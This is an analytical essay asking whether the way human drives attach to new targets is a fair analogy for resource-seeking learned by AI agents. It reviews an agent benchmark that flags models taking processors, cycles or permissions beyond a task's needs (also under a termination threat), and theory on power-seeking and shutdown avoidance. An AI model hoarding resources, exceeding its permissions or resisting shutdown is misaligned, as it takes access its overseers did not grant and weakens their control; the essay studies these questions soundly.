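# Is the way human drives find new targets a valid analogy for acquisitiveness learned by AI?

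## What is being compared, and what would make the comparison valid?

Some people go on accumulating money long after they have any use for more. An AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks with little supervision, could do something that looks similar by reserving forty processors for a job that needs four and keeping them when the job is over. Some writers on AI safety think the resemblance is more than superficial. Human appetites for status and possessions took shape in small ancestral societies, and they now attach to salaries, careers and online followings, which did not exist then. These writers suggest that a taste for resources learned in training could likewise attach to whatever resources an AI system encounters later. Sceptics answer that an AI system has no inborn reward system, that its habits may fail in unfamiliar settings, or that any greed it shows imitates human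 writing.

Psychologists have reproduced the human side of this comparison in the laboratory. It is hard to study because a person who works long hours may have good reasons, such as saving for retirement, emergencies or heirs. Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard* describes how the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues tried to remove such reasons. Their participants earned chocolates by listening to a harsh noise, and predicted how many chocolates they would eat. Those on a high rate of pay predicted 3.75 on average, earned 10.74 and ate 4.26, according to HuffPost. In *Overearning*, Hsee and his colleagues attribute the surplus to "mindless accumulation", meaning that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough.

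Participants who earned chocolates at a low rate listened for about as long as those who earned them at a high rate, and ended up with fewer than they thought they could eat. That pattern fits a crude rule about when to stop working better than it fits a craving for chocolates. So a person can accumulate a useless surplus without wanting it, and the same may be true of the agent with forty processors.

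Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, measure excess in AI agents in a comparable way. They put language models in charge of a Linux computer, define the minimum resources and permissions that each task requires, and flag an agent only when it exceeds that minimum, for example by diverting computing cycles from other processes. The method depends on knowing what a task requires, which they admit is often ambiguous. Exceeding the minimum may also be reasonable, since a careful engineer leaves some headroom.

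Acquisitiveness is a tendency to gain or keep resources, access or influence beyond what the task or need at hand requires. The word describes behaviour, whatever its cause. One possible cause is a drive, which is a lasting source of motivation that the person or system did not choose as a means to something else. In animals, drives are part of the nervous system. Retargeting happens when a drive attaches to something that did not exist, or did not matter, when the drive formed. For example, a concern for one's status in a band of a few dozen people can become a concern for one's follower count.

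### How a language-model agent is made

The agents are built around a language model, which is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers use an algorithm to set the weights rather than choosing them by hand. Each time the network produces an output, the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to make the next error smaller. After enough repetitions, the weights determine how the model responds to almost any input.

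Most of this happens in pretraining, where a language model learns to predict text that people wrote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that can continue nearly any kind of text, including text in which people haggle and hoard.

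Developers then train the base model further, partly on more examples to imitate and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score, called the reward signal, can come from human raters' preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

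"Reward" is a slightly misleading word for the training signal. The signal changes the model's weights but gives the model nothing to enjoy or save up. A model can receive thousands of high scores without acquiring any interest in scores. Computer scientists Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli write in a footnote to their 2022 paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, that reward shapes how a network generalises but does not guarantee that the trained agent will pursue reward outside the situations it trained on.

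Deployment is the release of the finished system into use. To turn a model into an agent, developers surround it with software called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a memory, a web browser and perhaps the ability to run commands, and lets it plan a step, take it, read the result and plan again. The model's weights don't change during ordinary use, though developers do release updates, often after more training. An agent that reserves too many processors one day will therefore have learned nothing from it by the next, unless someone trains the model on the episode or the scaffolding keeps a note of it.

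If the agent with forty processors has a lasting disposition, it is in the weights, and either pretraining or later training put it there. Otherwise, its behavior came from that day's instructions and surroundings. Azarm and colleagues try to separate these possibilities by running their tasks with and without a warning that the system will be terminated if it passes fewer than 70% of its tests. An agent that takes extra access only when given the warning is responding to pressure, while one that takes it either way seems more likely to have a lasting disposition.

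### Persistence and content

People use the human comparison to support two independent claims. The persistence claim is that a disposition formed in one setting persists in a new setting, where it is directed at new objects. The content claim is that the disposition will be acquisitive.

A model that learned to write tidy code and then tidied every spreadsheet it came across without being asked would show persistence, but the habit wouldn't be alarming. A model could also have the acquisitive content without persistence, if it learned to grab everything in the games it trained on but showed no sign of the habit when answering customers' emails.

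Evidence that seems to support both claims often supports only the first. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys. In new surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. This is hoarding in a sense, but it came from the design of the game. The agent needed keys to open chests, so training reinforced collecting them. If the game had rewarded delivering parcels, the same learning process might have produced an agent that kept giving things away.

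Old human appetites attach to new objects because of how appetites work, and the same may well happen in other things that learn. But humans have an appetite for possessions because of the conditions our ancestors lived in. No AI system has lived in those conditions, although its training might resemble them in some respects, and writers disagree about which part of the human story training corresponds to. Showing that learned dispositions carry over to new targets is therefore not enough to show that AI systems will be greedy.

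### What makes an analogy a good one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form of an analogical argument: S is similar to T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. Here S is the human case, T is a trained AI system, and Q is acquisitiveness that finds new objects. Philosophers, following John Maynard Keynes, call the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy.

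Counting similarities and differences is not enough to judge the strength of such an argument. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives a counterexample. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments: each thing has the relation to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it holds between A and C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments probably do too.

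Similarities and differences between brains and AI systems matter to the analogy only if they bear on how acquisitiveness arises. Both contain networks of things called neurons, both learn from experience in some sense, and researchers use the word "reward" for both. But biology only loosely inspired artificial neurons, and using the same word for two things doesn't show that they work the same way. Likewise, the fact that brains are wet and chips are dry isn't an objection to the analogy unless someone shows that wetness helps produce greed.

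Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 that an analogy should be judged by causal relations rather than by the number of similarities. The known similarities must be causally related, in the source case, to the feature one wants to infer, and the known differences must not include any property essential to that causal relation. A famous analogy in physics turned out to violate the second condition. Scientists modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid, very fruitfully, until they discovered that heat is not conserved. Conservation was central to the theory of flow, so Hesse considered the analogy no longer acceptable.

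The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both conditions are a little too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared a dozen properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and points attracted the fluid. His argument was good even though he knew of no causal link between those dozen properties and attraction to points. We also can't tell which differences are essential until we know what the analogy is for. Rectangles and boxes differ in many deep ways, but a mathematician who knows that the square has the largest area of any rectangle with the same perimeter has good reason to guess that the cube has the largest volume of any box with the same surface area.

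Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows for these cases. He requires a clear connection, which he calls the prior association, between the known similarities and the inferred feature in the source. He also requires some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known critical difference, meaning one that removes something the connection relies on.

Following Bartha's order, one has to explain what makes a human drive attach to new objects before looking for a counterpart in AI systems, because that explanation determines which differences between people and models undermine the analogy. If the brain's reward system drives new learning throughout life, and money and applause come to matter through that learning, then a deployed model with fixed weights lacks something critical. If the brain instead stores rough responses early on and applies them to anything sufficiently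 like the original object, then fixed weights are no obstacle to the analogy and might even make the stored response harder to lose.

The content claim has to be supported separately. For people, the prior association would be whatever made it advantageous, over many generations, to want more than they could use. For an AI system, the question is whether its training contained anything similar, such as tasks in which taking more than necessary raised the score.

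Even a valid analogy may establish little. Some analogies are meant to make a conclusion probable, others only to show that a hypothesis deserves investigation. Charles Darwin wrote that domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and he then looked for facts that natural selection would explain. An argument from human drives to AI systems could reasonably aim to give its conclusion similarly slight support, but testing that conclusion would require evidence of how AI systems actually behave.

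### Instrumental convergence needs no drive

An agent could also hoard processors without any human-like disposition. In a standard statement of instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things, including resources, because these would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. An agent that reserves forty processors because it calculates that a crash would ruin the job is doing what Bostrom's thesis predicts, and it values the processors only as a means to finish the job.

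Calculation and drive lead to different behaviour once a resource stops being useful. A calculating agent releases idle processors as soon as holding them has any disadvantage. An agent that seeks resources for their own sake, which researchers call intrinsic power-seeking, would keep them. Hsee's chocolate experiment puts people in roughly this position by removing the ordinary reasons to earn more. *SysAdmin* is less suited to distinguishing calculation from drive, because Azarm and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which extra access brings some advantage but isn't necessary. Evidence for instrumental convergence is therefore not evidence for the human analogy, and refuting either would not refute the other.

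Instrumental convergence depends partly on how an AI system selects plans. Some of its defenders regard it instead as a fact about the world, or about the set of possible plans. They argue that most plans that achieve something very difficult involve acquiring a great deal of power along the way. The world does determine which outcomes are reachable and how much chance of success an agent must give up if it sticks to safe plans, but whether the agent accepts that loss depends on how it selects plans. "Most plans" also presupposes some way of weighting plans, such as by length, and choosing a weighting means assuming something about how an AI system comes up with them.

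The dependence is visible in Turner and Tadepalli's mathematics. Their simplest case is the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings: the ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or Pac-Man survives to eat a cherry, or survives to eat an apple. Take any assignment of values on which death is strictly the best ending. Swap death's value with the cherry's, or with the apple's, and the result is two new assignments on which survival is best. Most assignments therefore favour staying alive, and the tendency does not require a perfect optimiser. It does require that the choice can shift. A decision procedure that Turner and Tadepalli label "stubborn" picks the ghost whatever the values are, and for that procedure the tendency vanishes. (They call a procedure "retargetable" when changing its parameters changes the outcomes it produces, which is a different matter from a drive's finding a new object.)

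Thorstad objects to a different step. He argues that agents will not necessarily pursue power (Goal Pursuit) just because it would help them reach their goals (Goal Realization), let alone pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit). Money would serve many of his own goals, he observes, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He does not think theorems show that agents will pursue power either. In an earlier result, from 2021, Turner and colleagues counted the ways of rearranging an agent's values and found that most of them favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever, and by the same method of counting, most agents would now tend to go there.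 He adds that most rearrangements of a decent person's values would favour crime, but that this tells us almost nothing about how lucky we are that the person is decent.

Thorstad's case is strongest against the catastrophic version. The example of the agent with forty processors requires only a mild form of Goal Pursuit, and he grants that most people pursue money in moderation. His reassurance about language models is also less well supported than the rest of the paper. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it can run commands.

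Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* uses decision theory to examine Bostrom's thesis. Thorstad concludes from Gallow's work that nobody can show AI agents will seek power in a worrying sense without making substantive assumptions about their nature and motives. The comparison with human drives is one proposal about which assumptions to make.

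## How do human drives find new targets?

People learn to value money because it leads to other things they value, so psychologists call it a secondary reward. Primary rewards, such as food and a mother's touch, satisfy needs that infants have from birth. *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards* (Matyjek, Meliss et al., 2020) classifies a Facebook thumbs-up as a secondary reward too, since its appeal comes from the social appreciation it stands for. If this is right, one explanation might cover the craving for both money and followers.

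### How a token acquires value

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, gives a version of that explanation in *Social drives 1* (2025), in which the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning. On this account, when a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is a signal inside its brain, not the cheese. The signals come from innate drives, which are circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and humans probably have dozens of them. When a signal arrives, the brain credits whatever concept was active just beforehand, and that concept then seems good as an end in itself. Byrnes calls this a desire. People can desire a nap or world peace in this sense without having a gene for either.

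The standard mathematical sketch of such learning fits on one line. Suppose an animal receives a token and food always follows. Let V be the value the animal has learned to place on the token, and r the size of the reward signal that the food triggers. A third number, α, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how far a single experience moves the estimate. After each experience the new value replaces the old one:

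V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the animal got and what it expected. Suppose r = 1, α = 0.5, and the token initially means nothing to the animal, so V = 0. The first pairing with food raises V to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. The second raises it to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and the third to 0.875. Each pairing closes half of the remaining gap, so V approaches 1 and learning slows as the food becomes less surprising.

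The calculation uses no information about the token itself, so a bottle top would work as well as a coin. If the food stops coming, r drops to 0, and the same rule lowers V from 0.875 to about 0.44 and then to about 0.22.

Value can spread from the token to similar objects and to events that lead to it. A new token that looks like the old one may start with some value, say 0.6, which experience then corrects. Value spreads to earlier events in a fuller version of the rule, known as temporal-difference learning, in which the learner counts any immediate reward plus the value of the next situation multiplied by a discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a token worth 1, a lever that delivers tokens will approach a value of 0.9, and a light that shows the lever is working will approach 0.81, even though food never directly follows either. A university degree could acquire some of its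 appeal in the same way, by leading to a job whose salary buys food.

### The raccoon that would not let go

*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a raccoon that held on to coins even though it earned food by giving them up. Keller and Marian Breland, commercial trainers who had worked with more than 6,000 animals, wanted the raccoon to put money in a piggy bank for a display. It easily learned to pick up a coin for food. When it also had to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When the Brelands required two coins per meal, it kept lowering the pair into the box and rubbing one against the other, sometimes for minutes, in what they called a "most miserly fashion". According to the rule, the raccoon should have given up the coins briskly, because the rubbing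 earned nothing and delayed the food. Instead, the rubbing got worse over time, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

The raccoon never had more than two coins and made no recorded attempt to get a third, although its behavior looks like avarice. The Brelands identified the rubbing as the "washing" that raccoons do with food, which may help strip the shell from a crayfish. Once the coin had become a sign of food, the raccoon began to handle it like food.

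The Brelands also trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a bank, usually four or five for each reward. At first the pigs did so eagerly, but over weeks they began to drop the coins, root at them and toss them in the air, until a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and did not get enough to eat in a day. Making the pigs hungrier strengthened the habit. Some chickens that had learned to peck plastic capsules off a slide began to drag them into the cage and pound them on the floor, almost always after the capsules had started to roll. A rolling capsule presumably resembles an insect more than a still one does.

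The Brelands named this pattern "instinctive drift". They selected their cases from years of practice and had no control groups, so their cases are weak evidence of how common the pattern is, although the trouble with the coins recurred in one pig after another. The cases do show that the update rule is incomplete. Learning made the coin important to the animal, but much of what the animal then did with it came from its species' inherited repertoire. Human hoarding may also be partly an inherited response to valuable things. If so, learning that money is valuable would explain why people want it, but not why they find it so hard to part with.

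### What brain recordings show about money

The brain has to recognise money before money can attract anyone, and coins are hard to tell by sight from worthless discs. *Fast and Automatic Activation of an Abstract Representation of Money* (Tallon-Baudry, Meyniel and Bourgeois-Gironde, 2011) studied this recognition using pictures of euros and Australian dollars, which were valid money, and of French francs and Finnish marks, which euro cash had replaced in 2002. The 16 participants, tested in France, had used euros and francs but had never handled the dollars or marks. They learned which of the coins were valid from a slideshow that took a few minutes. They then viewed the pictures and pressed a button whenever the same one appeared twice in a row, a task unrelated to money. Meanwhile, magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields that active neurons produce, recorded their brain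 responses.

Responses to valid and invalid coins differed 150 to 175 milliseconds after a picture appeared, in a region at the back of the brain that helps identify objects. The brain usually takes at least 300 milliseconds to tell a real word from an invented one. The difference between valid and invalid coins was about as large for the unfamiliar currencies as for the familiar ones, and scrambled versions of the pictures did not produce it. A coin's denomination affected the response only from 175 milliseconds onwards.

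These results suggest that people can come to categorize a new object as money from a single piece of information, without ever having bought anything with it. They don't show that anyone wanted the Australian dollars. Tallon-Baudry and her colleagues doubt that the early response reflects reward value, because the participants had never gained anything from the unfamiliar coins and received a fixed payment whatever they saw. The sample was also small, and the study used only two coins from each currency, so part of the effect might come from a visual difference that scrambling destroyed.

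Studies of wanting and enjoyment mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity. *Processing of primary and secondary rewards* (2013) pooled 87 such studies, with 1,452 participants, in which people won money, tasted food or saw erotic pictures. All three rewards activated the same network, which includes the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain that is central to motivation, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. But only money activated the foremost part of the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that expanded relatively late in evolution. Food and erotic pictures produced stronger responses in the anterior insula than money did, and erotic pictures produced an especially strong response in the amygdala.

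People will also work about equally hard for learned and innate rewards, at least in a simple task. *Visual Sexual Stimuli* (Gola, Wordecha and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments in which a cue announced either money, a learned reward, or an erotic picture, an innate one. Participants then had one second to press the correct button, and were about equally fast for both rewards. Those who made more effort for one reward than the other showed a matching difference in how their ventral striatum responded to the cues.

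Overlap on a brain scan does not establish that money has taken over the brain's system for food and sex, because each point on the scan averages the activity of many neurons. Matyjek and colleagues describe an experiment in which praise and money activated the same part of the striatum. When other researchers reanalysed the data with machine learning, the activity patterns for the two rewards were only slightly correlated, which suggests that some neurons respond to both and others to just one. Any difference between the brain's responses to a smile on a screen and a cash prize could also have several causes, because the smile is intangible, immediate and brief as well as social. The safest interpretation is that learned rewards share part of the older system and add to it.

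### A cue that became attractive overnight

In the update rule, the value of a cue changes only when the animal meets the cue and its outcome again. Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid straight into the mouth. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, the rats received a squirt of salt solution about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

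One night the researchers injected the rats with a hormone and a diuretic that mimic a severe shortage of salt, a condition these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they continued to ignore the third. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the attraction partly reversed, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

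The update rule cannot produce this result, because the rats wanted the lever before the salt had tasted pleasant to them. If disgust counts as r = −1, 50 pairings leave the lever's V very close to −1. Even if the salt now tasted delicious, with r = 1, and α were as high as 0.5, the first pleasant taste would only raise V to 0, and the rats would need a second to make it positive.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed solving this problem by letting the body's current state directly alter a cue's pull. The version that Robinson and Berridge apply to salt adds the logarithm of a state factor, κ, to the learned value. In the training state, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. In a state of salt hunger, κ is much larger. If the learned value is −1 and log κ is 2, for instance, the lever's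 pull becomes +1. Multiplying the learned value by a positive number would have left it negative. The rats had evidently learned that the lever signaled saltiness, and their desire depended on what saltiness was worth to them at the time.

This result challenged the dominant view in addiction research, which is that past rewards produce present craving. Learning still mattered, because the rats had to learn what the lever signalled. In earlier experiments, rats with a new salt hunger did not perform actions that would have earned them salt until they had tasted it again in that state. The instant change may therefore be limited to cues that the animal can see, smell or approach. Salt is also an ancient need with its own hormones, while no known hormone signals a shortage of money. The experiment is better evidence about what turns a target's attraction on and off than about how an entirely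 new target arises.

### Does the drive for status show lasting retargeting?

The raccoon and the rats learned what their coins and levers meant in one place, under one trainer. People, by contrast, pursue status for decades, in ways that did not exist when the drive evolved. Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, finds this impressive. The marks of status vary widely between cultures, and in modern societies they include money, technical skill, scientific citations and military success. Yet people reliably learn which marks count where they live, and some plan their careers around them.

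Tyre offers the drive for status as a partial exception to the claim that evolution failed to align humans with reproduction. In a later clarification, after conceding that the original essay was badly written, Tyre narrowed the argument to the claim that evolution can make people want things less closely tied to the senses than sweetness is. Male sexual preferences are tied to the senses fairly closely, because learning that an attractive woman is infertile does not make her less attractive. Status seems different, because Tyre cannot list sights and sounds that people want independently of prestige, and people seek prestige even on internet forums where they never see one another's faces.

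Tyre raised the obvious difficulty in a footnote, which is that "status" may simply be our name for whatever people turned out to seek. One commenter on the essay develops the point with an example from other primates, some of which treat being groomed as a mark of rank. Learning this did not make the commenter want to be groomed. If humans had evolved slightly different inclinations, we would have called whatever they sought "status", and they would still seem to pursue it accurately.

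Another commenter separates several claims that Tyre treats as one. People can use knowledge of the world to pursue prestige, and plan for it over years, without having a single unified goal or a goal that matches a target someone could specify in advance. Tyre's examples support the claims that people use such knowledge and make such plans. Testing the other two claims would require defining status independently of what people pursue and then checking whether they pursue it, and the commenter has not seen a definition precise enough to try. We can therefore be fairly confident that something carried over into modern life, but much less confident that it was a drive for status as such.

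In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger Dynomight tries to avoid choosing goals to fit modern behavior by considering only those that plausibly helped our ancestors to reproduce. This rules out watching short videos on a phone, however much people do it. Dynomight takes seven goals from the psychological literature and scores how strongly modern people still pursue each one. Status gets 10 out of 10, parenting 7 and friendship 6, and the average is 8.2. These scores are guesses ("I made up some numbers") and can't settle anything. The list of goals is more useful, because it includes food, safety, friends, status, finding and keeping a mate, and parenting, but no separate drive for possessions. By this classification, people who accumulate wealth are using it to pursue another goal, or once were.

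### Approval Reward

If people do not inherit a concept of status, some simpler signal might teach them to seek it. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes describes a hypothetical innate signal called Approval Reward, which responds to other people's feelings about oneself. In the central case, I receive a positive reward when someone paying attention to me seems pleased, and a negative one when they seem displeased. The signal's strength depends on whether I regard the person as a friend or an enemy and on how important they seem, so praise from someone I admire is more rewarding than praise from someone I barely notice. Byrnes thinks the brain tracks this importance through bodily arousal.

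Several familiar motives would follow from this one signal. People would seek credit for helping, avoid blame, want to be liked, and adopt the habits of those they look up to. For instance, thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and disregard forty-year-olds. The signal would not determine what a group admires. Each person cares about something partly because the others do, so a community can come to care intensely about almost anything, from baggy jeans to analytic philosophy.

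It is harder to explain how a signal tuned to people in the same room could fire when someone reads a compliment on a screen. Ordinary generalisation is not enough. A compliment online might start with some value because it resembles one in person, but if no reward signal followed, the update rule would gradually remove that value. Byrnes explains the solution with the example of a spider. Evolution can equip the brain to detect a large spider in view and respond with a negative signal, but the brain has no direct way to detect a spider that a person merely knows to be nearby. If the brain generalised only after the reward signal, people would soon learn that closing their eyes solves the problem, because the negative signal would stop.

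Byrnes therefore suggests that some generalisation happens before the reward signal, inside the circuitry that produces it. A part of the brain that learns to predict the presence of a spider also responds to the thought of one, and this sets off a real negative signal. The resemblance between the two situations therefore changes r as well as V. A V of 0.6 carried over from a similar situation fades to 0 if r is 0, but it stays at 0.6 for as long as the new situation triggers a real signal of 0.6. In a reply to Tyre, Byrnes says that the signal for status has to start with people meeting face to face, and that it then comes to fire in situations with a similar meaning, such as online interactions.

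The same mechanism would let people reward themselves by imagining approval. Byrnes identifies this with pride and suspects it may happen thousands of times a day. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien*, Byrnes uses it to explain why someone can save for three months to buy a car. Saving is pleasant from the first day because the saver feels proud of the plan and probably tells friends about it. (Byrnes expects AI systems that plan towards goals without a counterpart to this signal to be ruthless by default.) The same essay mentions people who take highly paid jobs to give the money away, and attributes the spread of this practice to a community that admires it. So a single social drive could lead one person to accumulate wealth and another to give it away, depending on what the people around them admire.

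Approval Reward explains a great deal of behaviour, but Byrnes infers it from that same behaviour. He acknowledges that the groups of neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies are, as far as he knows, "not yet known to science". Brain scans that show a response to praise are compatible with the theory but do not test it against rivals. A reader also objected that approval alone could not have started the practice of punishing people who break norms, because nobody who had never seen such punishment would expect it to win approval. Byrnes replied that anger over ordinary conflicts of interest could have come first. Once people had learned to read anger as a sign of what someone values, they could win approval by getting angry at the right things. The reader found this plausible, but it means that Approval Reward can explain the punishment only in combination with other drives.

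The theory also weakens Tyre's conclusion. Someone who is constantly flattered may have little real standing, and powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers. Byrnes thinks people might become addicted to digital friends that praise them for everything. If that happened, the drive would turn out to aim at signs of approval, which used to accompany status more reliably.

Researchers still disagree about how much of human acquisitiveness is innate and how much is cultural. Lecture slides from the University of Utah (2020) summarise a study by the anthropologists Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi, which found that higher-status men had greater reproductive success, whether status was measured by wealth, hunting skill, physical strength or political influence. This could have favoured an inherited readiness to strive for whatever the local culture values, which may or may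 not be owning things. The slides also suggest that the link between status and reproductive success has probably disappeared in modern industrial societies, and raise the question of whether the desire for resources has become an end in itself.

### What retargeting needs

Four conditions must hold for a drive to attach to something new by this mechanism and for the resulting desire to last and stay within limits. One is a persistent source of reward. Money stays appealing partly because it continues to buy food and impress other people. Byrnes maintains that desires last only if they "capture a real persistent pattern in the reward function", and that the brain otherwise unlearns them promptly. This may overstate how quickly unlearning happens. Gola and colleagues describe an experiment in which abstract patterns first appeared together with erotic pictures. After the pictures stopped,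 these patterns were no more likely than others to lead to money, but participants still tended to choose them. Most of the effect came from people with compulsive sexual behaviour. A learned attraction can evidently last for a while after its source is gone, and for longer in some people than in others.

Learning also has to continue. Byrnes stresses that the brain keeps revising desires throughout life, rather than finishing its training before it starts to act. An army officer who becomes an academic has to learn that colleagues care about citations, not medals, and then start to care about citations too. Without further learning, the officer could still be drawn to things that resemble medals, such as academic prizes. That would be a kind of retargeting, but it would depend on resemblance alone, and experience could not strengthen or correct it.

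The third requirement is generalising to new objects neither too narrowly nor too broadly. People must generalise enough that they don't have to learn the value of every new banknote from scratch, but not so much that they hoard buttons. Tallon-Baudry's participants generalised to a foreign dollar but not to a familiar franc. The new attraction lasts only if the reward signal also responds to the new object, or if the object regularly leads to something that triggers the signal.

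Finally, drives need regulators, such as satiation and competing drives, or an animal would eat until it died of thirst. The salt-deprived rats show how quickly a bodily state can change what is attractive. But a regulator that controls pursuit of the original object may not control pursuit of its substitute. In Hsee's chocolate experiment, fullness limited how much people ate but apparently not how much chocolate they earned.

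## Which part of the human story corresponds to training an AI?

People's innate reward signals come from natural selection, while their interest in follower counts comes from learning within one lifetime. Training an AI system could correspond to either process, so a trained model's dispositions could be like hunger, which evolved, or like a taste for money, which is learned. Some writers prefer to compare training with the breeding of dogs and livestock, because developers decide what to reward, whereas no one decides what natural selection favors.

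On the AI side, the optimiser is gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights. The learner is the network, the reward is the score it earns in training, and the environment changes when it moves from training tasks to real use. The table shows what fills each role in the three comparisons.

| | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime | Training as breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
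| Optimiser | Natural selection | The brain's learning rules | Breeders' choice of which animals mate |
| Reward | Surviving descendants | Signals from innate drives | Traits that breeders want |
| Learner | A population's genes | One person's brain | A breed's genes |
| Change of environment | From small bands to modern cities | From one job, town or stage of life to another | From the farm to a new owner or the wild |
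| An AI's dispositions resemble | Innate drives | Learned wants | A bred temperament |
| What follows for acquisitiveness | A model may have a built-in taste for resources that helped it in training, and keep it when they no longer help | A model is drawn to what its training rewarded, and needs further learning or a close resemblance to find new targets | A model is acquisitive if developers favour acquisitive models, knowingly or not |

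### Training as evolution

The best-known version of the evolution comparison is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* presents the comparison as a warning against the natural assumption that developers who keep selecting for friendly responses will end up with a friendly AI. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Similarly, our ancestors' liking for sweetness led them to energy-rich food, but people now put sucralose in their coffee, which gives them the sweetness without the energy.

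An AI system could learn to seek resources for their own sake in the same way. Suppose that agents with spare computing power finished more of their training tasks. The trained agent might then seek spare computing power as people seek sweetness, and keep gathering it even when no task required it.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, the pessimist relies on evolution because, he says, it is our only example of an optimisation process that produced a general intelligence. He admits that natural selection differs from gradient descent but considers the differences irrelevant to the lesson he draws.

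Yudkowsky and Soares give the differences more weight. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, explains that natural selection could shape the brain only through a genome of about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, and genes that made people real friends were a compact way to achieve that. Gradient descent directly adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, which can hold an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so it has less need for compact solutions. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training would not reproduce human friendship or honesty, even if its tasks exactly matched the lives of early humans.

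If the difference in storage between a genome and a large network is a reason to doubt that AI systems will be kind by nature, it should also be a reason to doubt that they will be greedy by nature. A general liking for possessions is also a compact solution, because no genome could list every occasion on which a spare tool might be useful. A large network could store thousands of narrow habits, such as requesting more memory after a certain kind of crash, and these might never extend to anything new. Gradient descent still has some bias towards simple solutions, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, so a general taste for resources remains possible.

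They also doubt that evolution would produce the same values if it started again from roughly the jellyfish stage. If they are right, the evolution comparison can support the claim that a trained system may want something its developers did not intend, but not the claim that it will want resources.

Jacob Cannell rejects the premise that human evolution went wrong. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. Archaeologists have also found no ruins left by earlier species that stopped reproducing as they became more intelligent, which we might expect to find if intelligence regularly broke the link between drives and reproduction.

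A commenter replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations, and that a gene can do this while the population shrinks. For example, a population might have 500 animals with a gene that helps its carriers but harms the whole group, and 500 without it. If each carrier leaves 0.95 offspring on average and each non-carrier 0.90, the next generation has 475 carriers and 450 others. The gene's share has risen from 50% to 51.4%, while the population has fallen by 7.5%. Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and whole species, but the commenter considered this a much weaker force.

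The commenter seems right about what selection favours, and choosing population size as the goal because humans have done well by it has the same problem as defining status as whatever people turned out to seek. But this disagreement matters little for acquisitiveness, because Cannell accepts that evolution did not design people to pursue copies of their genes directly, and a species can multiply ten-thousandfold while its members hoard.

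### Training as a lifetime

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the evolution comparison matches up the wrong things. His essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) mainly addresses the conjecture that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable in many fields at once, while the methods that kept them well behaved stop working. People who expect this "sharp left turn" often cite the sudden rise of human civilisation.

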